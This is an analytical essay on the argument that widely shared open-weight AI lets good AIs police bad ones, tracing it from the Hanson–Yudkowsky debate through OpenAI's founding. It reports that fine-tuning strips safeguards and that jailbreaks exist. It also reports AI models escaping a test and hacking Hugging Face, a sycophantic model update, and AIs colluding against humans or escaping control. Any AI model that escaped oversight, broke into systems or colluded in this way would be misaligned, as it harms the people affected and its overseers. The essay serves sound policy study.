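# The "good AI versus bad AI" argument for open-source AI, from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate to 2026

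## What the argument claims and what it depends on

According to the "good AI versus bad AI" argument, or good-AI argument for short, powerful artificial intelligence is safer when many people have it, because the AIs that serve people who want to prevent harm will outnumber or overpower the AIs that do harm. Its advocates mostly use it to defend companies that publish their models for anyone to download. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, probably its best-known advocate, likens the good AIs to a police force.

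Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human help, attacks a hospital's network. It uses a server that nobody has updated to steal a technician's password, then moves towards the patient records, which it will encrypt so that its owner can demand a ransom. A second agent, working for the hospital, reads the network's logs around the clock. It detects the password in use at an odd hour and disconnects the machine where it is being used. According to the good-AI argument, the second agent will win often enough that the hospital is better off if both sides can get strong AI than if only a few companies have it.

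### What downloading a model allows

Current AI models consist largely of weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted during training until the model gives useful output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet (a hosted or closed model), or it can publish the weights (an open-weight model). Most open-weight models don't meet the standard for "open source" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, because their developers don't publish the training code and data, though people commonly call them open source.

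Someone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, with no account and no provider watching. This appeals to hospitals because patient records never leave the building. Someone who has the file can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples they choose. Fine-tuning might teach the model the vocabulary of radiology or teach it to stop refusing requests.

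A developer has broadly two ways to stop a model from helping someone break into a hospital. It can train the model to refuse, and it can add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and remove the refusals by fine-tuning. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They expect no permanent fix, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make safeguards laborious to remove.

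Running and retraining the largest models takes serious hardware and skill, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think that the danger from the most capable open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The UK AI Security Institute still considers removable filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this can work for hacking, because breaking into a hospital's systems and defending them require such similar knowledge.

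The developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that distributes models. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, and Hugging Face could have deleted its copy, which would have deterred casual users. But the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

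So it matters to the hospital whether the attacker rented his AI model or downloaded it. If he rents a hosted model, the provider may refuse the request, notice a suspicious pattern, or close the account. Hosted models are still far from secure. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But a provider can patch a hosted model once it learns of a jailbreak. If the attacker downloaded his model, the developer may never learn of the attack.

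### Misuse and rogue AI

The "bad AI" in the argument can be either a misused AI or a misaligned one. A misused AI does harm because a person directs it to, as with the ransom gang at the hospital. A misaligned AI has aims that differ from what its developers and users intend, which can happen without malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the original spot.

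A rogue AI is a misaligned AI acting outside human control. At the hospital, this would be an agent that breaks in without being told to, perhaps because something in the records would help it finish another task. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models did something similar in July 2026, when they escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face without any employee's direction.

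The good-AI argument has two forms. In the misuse form, if everyone has AI, most of it will be controlled by people who want hospitals protected, because few people want to attack them. In the rogue-AI form, if some AIs come to act against everyone's wishes, the many that still do as people ask will stop them. The two forms are easy to confuse, but evidence for the first may not support the second.

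The argument is weaker for rogue AI than for misuse, mainly because of where the majority of good AIs comes from. In cases of misuse, an AI takes its aims from its user, so if most users mean well, most AIs will behave well. A rogue AI gets its aims from training, and the number of well-meaning people has no bearing on how often training goes wrong. The same failure may also appear in many places at once. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie a large share of applications, their unresolved flaws produce correlated failures. If a hospital's agent and the agent attacking it are both copies of a model whose training went wrong, a thousand more copies on the hospital's side won't help.

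The attacker's strength may also differ. A criminal with a downloaded model has, at best, what everyone else can download. A rogue AI may be a laboratory's newest model, which no hospital has. Perrigo cites the common estimate that open models were three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that criminals using AI would give more warning than an AI planning a takeover. He expects criminals to do visible damage early, perhaps a billion-dollar hack or a couple of deaths, and governments to then step in. A superintelligent AI would avoid alerting anyone until it was ready to win. He concludes that society can wait for the first small disaster before acting on misuse of open weights, but not before acting on the risk of an AI takeover.

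Much of the recent evidence concerns only misuse. At the end of October 2026, Lambert (2026) reexamined his view that the danger was exaggerated in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He considered a surge of newly disclosed software vulnerabilities, a run of reported hacks, and a test in which the research group Epoch AI used an open model, GLM-5.3, to build a working attack on the Firefox browser. If hospitals come through this wave of vulnerabilities and hacks intact, the misuse form of the argument will look stronger, but whether AIs would restrain other AIs will remain an open question.

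Separating misuse from loss of control can also favour openness. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more of a risk than keeping them closed. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in that finding. A lack of evidence for an effect is also weak evidence that there is none. Still, a person could consistently believe that open weights help criminals but make little difference to the risk of rogue AI.

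### The five premises

In both forms the argument rests on five premises, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

1. Defenders have AI about as capable as the attackers' AI (*parity*). Open weights help here, since the hospital can download whatever the criminal can. They help less against someone with a stronger private model, and how much less depends on the frontier lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.
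2. Most computing power serves people who want to prevent harm (*resource advantage*). Two sides with the same model are unequal if one can run a thousand copies and the other ten.
3. With parity and more resources, defence succeeds (*defensive advantage*). This turns on the offence–defence balance, which is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with the cost of preventing the attack. The attacker needs one forgotten server and the hospital has to find them all, though the hospital can at least search its own network openly.
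4. The defenders' AIs do what the defenders want and do not join the other side (*loyalty*). The hospital's agent has to report an intruder even when the intruder is a copy of itself.
5. Defenders and their AIs have permission to act, and are willing to act, in time (*freedom to act*). An agent that must wait for a manager's approval before it disconnects a machine at three in the morning may be too late. Hugging Face's defenders met another version of the problem when a hosted model's guardrails got in their way, as a commentary from the think tank CEPA recounts.

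Even if defenders have more resources than attackers in total, many of them may have less than the attackers they face. Most computing power may well belong to people who wish hospitals no harm, but most of it is used for other things, and a small hospital with two IT staff cannot draw on it.

To some extent, strength in one premise makes up for weakness in another. A hospital with a slightly older model may still be able to defend itself by running more copies or giving them wider permissions. Loyalty is the exception, because more computing power and wider permissions make a disloyal agent more dangerous. Other AIs might monitor the first ones, but someone would then have to verify the monitors, a task that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a research priority.

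An online explainer, *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, lists two requirements for the plan: a defensive AI that is reliably on the right side, which nobody yet knows how to build, and a lasting strategic advantage over any AI that is not. The first requirement can work against the second, because whatever makes an AI trustworthy may also make it slower or narrower. People in the field call this the alignment tax. Dynomight points out in *The second system problem* that a guardian AI with this handicap will still lose if someone else builds an AI without the same restrictions.

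### Safer than what?

The argument depends on all five premises being true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). That looks like a poor basis for publishing a dangerous model.

Advocates claim that wide distribution leads to less harm than leaving the strongest models with a few companies, which does not require defence to win every time. The alternative has its own requirements. The companies must keep their weights from thieves, their AIs must be loyal, and the people in charge must not abuse them. A hospital that relies on one of these companies must be able to count on it, though the company could raise its prices, suffer an outage, or refuse a request that resembles an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed case of stolen weights as of December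 2025, but cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed open letter, says that relying on closed models alone "is not inherently safe". Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* warns of superintelligence in the hands of a few people, businesses or governments, "or AI itself".

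Power is most concentrated in a unipolar world, which one AI or its owner dominates. A multipolar world has many AIs of comparable power. Which one comes about may depend on takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. If takeoff is fast and happens inside one project through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next, everyone else could soon fall too far behind to catch up. Publishing weights does not by itself make a world multipolar, because a world full of downloaded models would be unipolar if one laboratory privately had a far better model. A world can also be multipolar in a sense without published weights, as when four companies have rival closed models.

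Because the claim is comparative, showing that one premise is weak is not enough to refute it. A critic has to show that the weakness does more damage when many people hold the weights than when few do. If AIs turn out to be unreliable allies, that is bad for the hospital, but it is also bad for a company whose own AIs run its data centres, and if nobody outside has a comparable model, nobody outside can stop those AIs. If attackers have the edge over defenders, the harm from open release depends on how many attackers it adds to those who would have got a strong model anyway, by theft, by a jailbreak, or from a less careful developer. The critic's case is not hard to make if one person with a strong model could do harm that no defence can prevent or repair, because then every additional holder adds to the risk.

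Advocates of open release must make the comparison too, since a list of the ways closed companies can fail does not show that open release is safer. The choices also differ because, as Tse and colleagues stress, a company can later publish a model it holds back today but cannot take back one it has published. Analysts often compare the options by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This measure suits a comparative argument, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions about applying it one release at a time. Each new open model may add so little to what the hospital's attackers could already download that every release seems acceptable, even as the total risk keeps rising.

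## Hanson, Yudkowsky and whether one AI would outrun the rest

Good AIs can police bad ones only if there are many AIs of roughly similar strength. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks debating on the blog Overcoming Bias whether AIs would be so evenly matched. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with a transcript of their 2011 live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. "Foom" refers to an AI improving itself very fast.

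Both men expected enormous change. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson thought people would learn to run copies of human brains as software, which would transform the labour market and the economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to recursive self-improvement, which might within weeks or even hours make one system smart enough to take over the world. Hanson thought that sometime in the next century the world economy might shift, over several years, to growing a hundred or a thousand times faster.

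Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about how fast AI would take off than about whether the takeoff would be local or global. In a local takeoff, one project or one AI goes from unremarkable to far ahead of everyone else, mostly by its own efforts. In a global takeoff, the whole economy speeds up together, with many firms and many AIs trading improvements. Yudkowsky remarked that most of his critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

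### Hanson's case for many small improvements

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which finds a set of tools that each help improve the others. It keeps the improvements private until it can undercut most industries at once. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and thought anyone worried about a self-improving AI should have to answer the same question about it.

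The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a team to do it, and in 1968 they gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, but he thought tools also need thousands of small insights before they make anyone much more productive, and that those usually come from a large community of builders and users.

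Hanson's "Friendliness Factors" lists what widens or narrows the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few design choices, when one win helps with the next, and when whoever arrives first can easily seize something valuable. It narrows when competitors buy from one another, when they build to common standards, and when information leaks. Hanson granted that some contests had a single winner, since our form of life seems to have wiped out every other. The winners in farming and industry gained a much smaller lead, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added several, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round.

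Hanson distinguished an AI system's architecture, the few features that matter most and are hardest to swap out, from its content, the many small parts that a developer can add one at a time. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, he argued, and firms competing for customers settle on standards that let them share it, the whole AI sector could grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. A project could pull far ahead only if architecture mattered a great deal and the project had one deep architectural insight after another. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that fell far short. He saw AI researchers recombining a few old architectural ideas. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities, arguing that nobody fears a genius will discover the deep theory of cities and build one that beats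 all the others, because a city works well by getting a lot of details right.

### Yudkowsky's case for a runaway

Yudkowsky's main argument concerns a feedback loop, which he illustrated with a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total she has received grows in a straight line, y = m·t, where m is the yearly payment and t the number of years. If she buys more bonds with the interest, each payment depends on how much she has already accumulated, so dy/dt = m·y and the total grows exponentially.

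In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he argued that AI research would go through a similar change. Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially while human brains have stayed about the same, but an AI that can do AI research can improve its own ability to do that research. In his simple model, computing power grows as y = eᵗ as long as human brains do the research. If the researchers instead run on the computers they design, the equation becomes dy/dt = eʸ. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at a finite time C, which depends on the starting point, though he didn't take the infinity literally.

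He also stressed that such a loop can fizzle. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, can optimise itself once, gain perhaps 50 per cent, and never improve again. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for revising its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought that fizzling and exploding were the likely outcomes, because a steady climb at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons, but grows exponentially if it leads to 1.0006. He thought Engelbart's work had fizzled, because better computer tools had made Engelbart's team only slightly better at making tools.

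Other things could make a slowly improving AI speed up suddenly. "Hard Takeoff" describes an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, until it takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Evolution took about five million years to make the hominid brain five times larger, whereas a program might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky expected another jump when an AI came to understand AI theory as well as its builders did.

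None of this makes a takeoff local, because many AIs could in principle go through it together. Yudkowsky's case for locality was that AIs have difficulty sharing what they learn. The AI programs of 2008 hardly ever did so. If two AIs each learn what an apple is, neither can read the other's stored concept, even when both run the same code. An AI's improvements to itself would therefore stay with that AI, as would the further improvements they made possible.

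Hanson answered in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every technology starts in a jumble of incompatible designs and then converges. Academics rarely bother with compatibility, because they are paid to write papers, but companies selling software do. He also found the growth equations unpersuasive, because anyone can get a curve that goes to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns and everything else. In practice dozens of factors change together, some of them speeding each other up, and the result is usually exponential growth. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI could build the equipment for a takeover without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently clever AI would have no trouble with cover stories. Hanson remained incredulous that a week-old AI could order a few proteins by mail and use them to build an industry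 stronger than the rest of the world.

Neither man's picture of how AI would be built has held up well. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he defended Cyc, Lenat's attempt to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Today's leading models learned mainly from vast amounts of text. Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks and suspected that a desktop computer could run a mind of roughly human ability. Hanson has so far been closer to right about how easily AI systems could share what they learn. Most developers now use one family of architectures, the transformer, and anyone can copy an open-weight model with everything it has learned. But transferring a model's knowledge to a different model is harder than copying it, so Yudkowsky's point about translation still partly holds. How far ahead the leaders are today is a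 separate question that depends on data neither man had.

### Whether the AIs' law would protect people

If no AI gets far ahead of the rest, people still have to live among many powerful AIs. Hanson thought they could, for reasons that have little to do with good AIs fighting bad ones. He wrote in "Wrapping Up" that strangers cooperate on a large scale because fighting destroys the resources they would be fighting over and because they have institutions, such as property rights, that make deals reliable. AIs of comparable power would need the same institutions to deal with one another. He thought they would not exterminate humans, mainly because doing so would threaten the rules that protect the AIs from each other.

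In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky objected that it is much easier to show that AIs will not zoom ahead of each other than that they will not collectively zoom ahead of people. Unless AIs had some built-in regard for people, he argued, they would all gain by cutting slow, defenceless humans out of the system, which he called "a trivial coordination problem". He also thought Hanson underrated how much human commerce depends on an inborn sense of honour. Where that sense is weak, he said, police stop buses to collect bribes, and without any restraint at all they would shoot the passengers and loot the bodies. Hanson replied that honour helps locally, but large-scale cooperation depends on institutions. He argued that AIs would want to keep those institutions, and that it would be far from easy for them to agree to exterminate one group while doing so.

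Some history supports Yudkowsky here. European powers settled their colonial claims with one another by treaty while taking land from the people who lived there, and this did not make the treaties collapse. The humans in Hanson's scenario would start in a better position, since they would already own property under the law the AIs inherited. But they would still depend on the AIs having something to lose by changing that law.

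Hanson returned to the subject in 2009 with *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He had just attended a workshop where most participants agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had overlooked the greater importance of shared law. Someone choosing a country to retire to looks for cheap goods, familiar company, and protection from theft and violence, not for the inhabitants' answers to a values survey. Once robots are far more capable than people, he argued, humans will be like retirees, with few skills to sell but with savings. If the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, even a modest share of a very rich world should pay for a comfortable life, and the robots' other values won't matter much.

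This is a different kind of safety from the one in the good-AI argument. The hospital in the earlier example needs an agent on its side, whereas Hanson's retiree needs only that the powerful AIs all have reasons to respect a law that happens to cover her. If he is right, loyalty matters much less than the good-AI argument assumes. One commenter on the post asked why people who can build robots that value obedience to law shouldn't give them other good values as well. Another came much closer to the good-AI argument than Hanson's post does, suggesting that the scheme could not work under a single dominant AI but might if AIs were plentiful and kept each other in check, as rival elites have sometimes done.

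In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky argued for a "singleton" over a world of many independent powers. The term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and it means a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which could be an AI or a democratic world government. Without one, Yudkowsky expected rival powers to waste enormous resources on defence and on racing to seize more, and he saw no way to stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in private. He hoped to build the first superintelligence carefully enough that it would pursue what is good for people. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, his fallback was a constitution that binds everyone, with a majority in ultimate control.

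Hanson thought that announcing such a project sounded like declaring war on everyone else. In "Total Tech Wars" he argued that any new technology can look like a fight to the finish, and that it becomes one once a substantial group believes it is. He preferred firms that seek profits and come to depend on one another. Yudkowsky replied that he had not stabbed anybody and that he shopped at supermarkets like everyone else.

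### When sharing would make a difference

In a comment on that post, Yudkowsky described three ways the technology could develop. On the smoothest path, nobody comes to dominate even if every participant keeps its work secret. On a somewhat steeper path, a secretive leader can compound its advantage until it dominates, but nobody dominates if everyone shares. On a path with cliffs, participants can share everything they know today and one of them will still make the next discovery tomorrow, gaining the option of taking over the world. He put AI on the third path. He added that a participant could stop sharing, keep watching what the others publish, and build up private advantages on top.

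Advocates of open weights need something like the middle path. On the smooth path, there would be many comparable AIs anyway, so advocates would have to defend openness on other grounds, such as price or privacy. With cliffs, publishing today's models does not give defenders anything to match a later runaway AI, so they would lose parity when they most needed it and nothing could police the winner. If no AI outruns the rest, AIs could police one another, but only if defence works and the defending AIs stay on the human side. Yudkowsky's warning that AIs might find it easy to act together against people applies even without a runaway AI.

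Hanson was arguing about competition and law in 2008, and did not defend open weights. Some of what he said helps their advocates, especially his view that leaks and common standards keep competitors close together. His remedies are harder for them to use. He wanted developers to buy shares in each other's projects and to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs might do, just as he would let a neighbour raise pit bulls only if the neighbour could pay for the bites. Fear of those payments would make developers test their AIs and slow down when necessary. With open weights, though, whoever runs a dangerous copy may be untraceable or unable to pay.

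### What they have said since

Yudkowsky has admitted that during the 2010s deep learning, the method behind current AI, scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied, but this did not reassure him. He firmly predicts that an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would run away. He is less sure about weaker systems, but does not take his uncertainty as a sign that they are safe. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Yudkowsky went on to say that there was basically nothing left to do and that people should die with dignity.

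Hanson has moved much less. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists an August 2023 interview headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". In July 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, whose views are close to Yudkowsky's, aiming to resume the 2008 argument in light of recent progress in AI. Shapira reported in *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (2024) that his own probability of doom was around 50 per cent and Hanson's was below 1 per cent. Much as in 2008, one of their topics was how far long-run trends in economic growth can predict what AI will do.

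## OpenAI's 2015 case for many AIs and the first replies

Seven years after Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether the world would have many comparable AIs, the founders of a new research laboratory set out to create such a world. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that it would do non-commercial research and share it widely, and that backers had pledged up to $1 billion.

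Musk worried about Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind and whose co-founder Larry Page did not share his fears about AI. Greenspun, in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk on a dinner where the founders discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or many independent ones would be safer. They chose many independent systems because they expected these to stop bad AIs, much as people work together to stop evil actors. Musk wanted something like Linux, the free operating system that no one company controls.

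### The "Dr. Evil" question

The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman when OpenAI launched. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, and promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether that would empower him if he were Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question and said the founders had debated it quite a bit.

Altman answered that most humans are good, and that together they contain the bad ones. He thought it more likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" than that a single AI would dominate, vastly stronger than all the rest. He said that if that one AI went off the rails or Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract it. Musk told Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it.

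Altman's answer conflates the two forms of the good-AI argument, because the goodness of most humans is a reason for hope about Dr. Evil but not about an AI that goes off the rails. He gave no reason to think defence would succeed against an attacker with similar AI. On loyalty, Musk said only that it would be good to tie AI to "an extension of individual human will". Altman also compared many AIs only with a single AI of almost unlimited power, and left out a world in which several companies keep rival models private.

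### Alexander's careful and careless developers

Six days after the launch, Alexander (2015) argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that the founders were guarding against the wrong danger. He imagined that the elites of the 1920s feared the first country with an atomic bomb would rule everyone else, so they had their physicists invent a bomb that anyone could build from car parts and sent the instructions to every household. But a builder who made a mistake would blow up half the planet, so ordinary carelessness ended civilisation in less than a week, without anyone needing to be evil.

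Alexander thought Levy's question missed this. If Dr. Evil could really get a superintelligent AI to do what he wanted, people should celebrate, because at least somebody would be in control of it. Alexander instead imagined a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, so he skips the tests and wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would give Dr. Good an advantage by joining her, but she loses that advantage if she publishes her work. Even if she works out how to build a superintelligence and decides to wait, Dr. Amoral can download her plans and run them on his supercomputer.

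Alexander thought the severity of this problem depended on how fast AI takes off. If AI improves slowly, he expected many AIs at roughly the same level, which people could adjust until they cooperated. The main worry would then be who controls them, and he agreed that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. For a fast takeoff, he described an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Giving everyone an AI would then achieve little, because hardly any time would pass between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody really "has" an AI.

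He thought a fast takeoff was likely, for reasons similar to Yudkowsky's. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. Some limits on human intelligence, such as a head that has to fit through the birth canal, don't apply to computers. Once researchers had the basic principles, going from cow level to human level and beyond might take little more than adding zeros to the number of simulated neurons. The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks, because people got from spears to nuclear weapons mostly by accumulating knowledge, with much the same brains. His point about adding zeros was closer to what happened. Larger neural networks did turn out to be much more capable, though each extra zero required a great deal of hardware.

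Alexander's other objection was that people may be unable to control a powerful AI, whoever owns it. Google Maps, after years of work by very good engineers, still occasionally directed drivers off cliffs. Google could patch it, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist the patch. Testing an AI while it was weak might not show whether it would be safe later, because a superhuman AI has many more options than one as smart as a cow. He discussed this mainly as a problem for a fast takeoff and hardly considered a world in which AI improves over many years and people still can't reliably control it. In such a world, publication would spread flawed AIs widely, but people would also have more time to notice the flaws.

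Alexander also asked what the founders were protecting people from. He thought a company that slowly came to dominate AI would be like Microsoft, which dominated with Windows and then lost ground to Apple and Google. Governments could break up a company that became too strong, unless its AI advanced too fast for them to react, which would again be a fast takeoff. If an AI like that still obeyed its owner, Dr. Evil would be a real worry, and nobody should give him their research. Alexander thought even Google taking over the world would be much less harmful than human extinction. These comparisons are the weakest part of the essay. Windows never gave Microsoft anything that could replace an army, and Alexander relied on governments to restrain companies without asking what a government might do if it had the strongest AI itself.

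Alexander attacked two of the five premises, parity and loyalty. He argued that after a fast takeoff, whoever started first would have an AI that no defender could match, and the defenders' own AIs might not obey them. He didn't dispute that most people mean well, but thought this would make little difference when one careless developer could cause the disaster.

Secrecy helps, though, only if Dr. Good has a lead to protect. If careless teams were already close, Dr. Amoral might not need to download Dr. Good's work. People in the field had given Alexander the impression that careless teams were advancing faster than anyone expected, and he wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate attempt to get a careful team ahead with help from academics and open-source programmers.

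### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the released copy, wrote to Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The message linked to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded it to Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied the same morning.

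He accurately summarised the essay's argument that if a fast takeoff occurs and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He didn't dispute this, and expected OpenAI to publish less as its work advanced. He took the word "Open" as a promise to spread the benefits of AI widely, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

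Some of this caution predated the essay. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. His promise to Levy a few weeks later did not include this exception.

Altman's answer to Levy depends on many people controlling AIs of comparable strength, which Sutskever's reading of "Open" doesn't require. A company can share the benefits of AI, for example through cheap services, while keeping sole control of the AI, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check it. Even so, the founders kept using the argument. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk draft answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*. He planned to say that many agents of about the same capability could keep any one bad actor in check, but also that OpenAI might not always give its research away and didn't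 claim to have all the answers.

### Bostrom on which openness helps

The most thorough early analysis was Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), a first version of which he had published as a technical report in 2016. He mostly used "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He judged it by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people whom AI makes powerful to use it for the common good.

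In the short run he thought nearly any increase in openness would do good, because useful techniques would spread faster. His concern was the last stage of a race to superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more developers have nearly the best AI and the leader's margin shrinks. A team that has a working AI but needs six more months to build and test its controls can take that time if it leads by a year, but if it leads by a month it has to skip the work or let a less careful team overtake it. A team with a small lead would face the same choice if its safety method made the AI a hundred times slower. Having more developers near the front also makes it likelier that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

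This is a more general version of Alexander's race, since it doesn't require a malicious developer or a takeoff within weeks. But it depends on how much of an advantage being first gives. If a careful developer that finishes second can still protect itself and others, losing the lead matters much less.

Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, and quoted Musk's remark to Levy as one of OpenAI's stated motives. But he described a case in which openness could make this more likely. If building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and a lone researcher has probability *p* of finding each one within some period, the chance of finding them all is *p*ᵏ. A larger group with a higher probability *q* of finding each idea is (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed. If *p* is 10 per cent, ten researchers working together have a *q* of about 65 per cent (1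 − 0.9¹⁰). They are nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher when success takes five ideas, but only 6.5 times as likely when four of the five are already public.

Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it illustrates his point that openness helps small teams, including Dr. Evil's, when the last obstacle is a missing idea. When the last obstacle is computing power, openness helps those who can afford the computers, mostly existing governments and wealthy companies. He thought it unclear which obstacle would come last.

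He also examined the idea that other AIs would restrain one that escaped control, and found it "quite problematic as an argument for openness". Competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Open development could make shared flaws more common, because more laboratories would build on the same code. AIs can also interact in ways nobody planned, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 "Flash Crash" on the US stock market. Even if the AIs balanced one another, one might make a breakthrough that ended the balance. And in a world of many independent powers, a technology that makes attack much easier than defence, such as an easily engineered microbe, could lead to catastrophe.

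Bostrom described conditions under which many AIs might make people safer. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI or coalition of AIs would be strong enough to seize control, and the AIs would compete for human customers as companies do. He thought this arrangement would probably also require a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs. Without one, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with a stronger power that looked likely to win. Hanson had been more hopeful, because he expected the AIs to uphold the law out of self-interest.

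Bostrom favoured kinds of openness that reveal little about how to build a powerful AI. He thought sharing safety techniques was unambiguously good, provided it didn't give away too much else. Outsiders who can examine a project may correct its developers' optimism, since developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities. Openness about goals and governance also helps, because developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to rush. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, drew on the first version of Bostrom's paper to suggest a compromise in which developers could publish the code that defines an AI's objective and withhold the code that pursues it. The public could then check the goal without being able to run the AI.

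Bostrom considered starting open and closing later, which Sutskever had proposed in an email that was still private. He thought this might work because anything a laboratory published early would have spread by the final stage anyway. But a laboratory that keeps the option of closing can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, and preventing a monopoly was one of the main reasons to want openness.

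### What changed when AI became expensive

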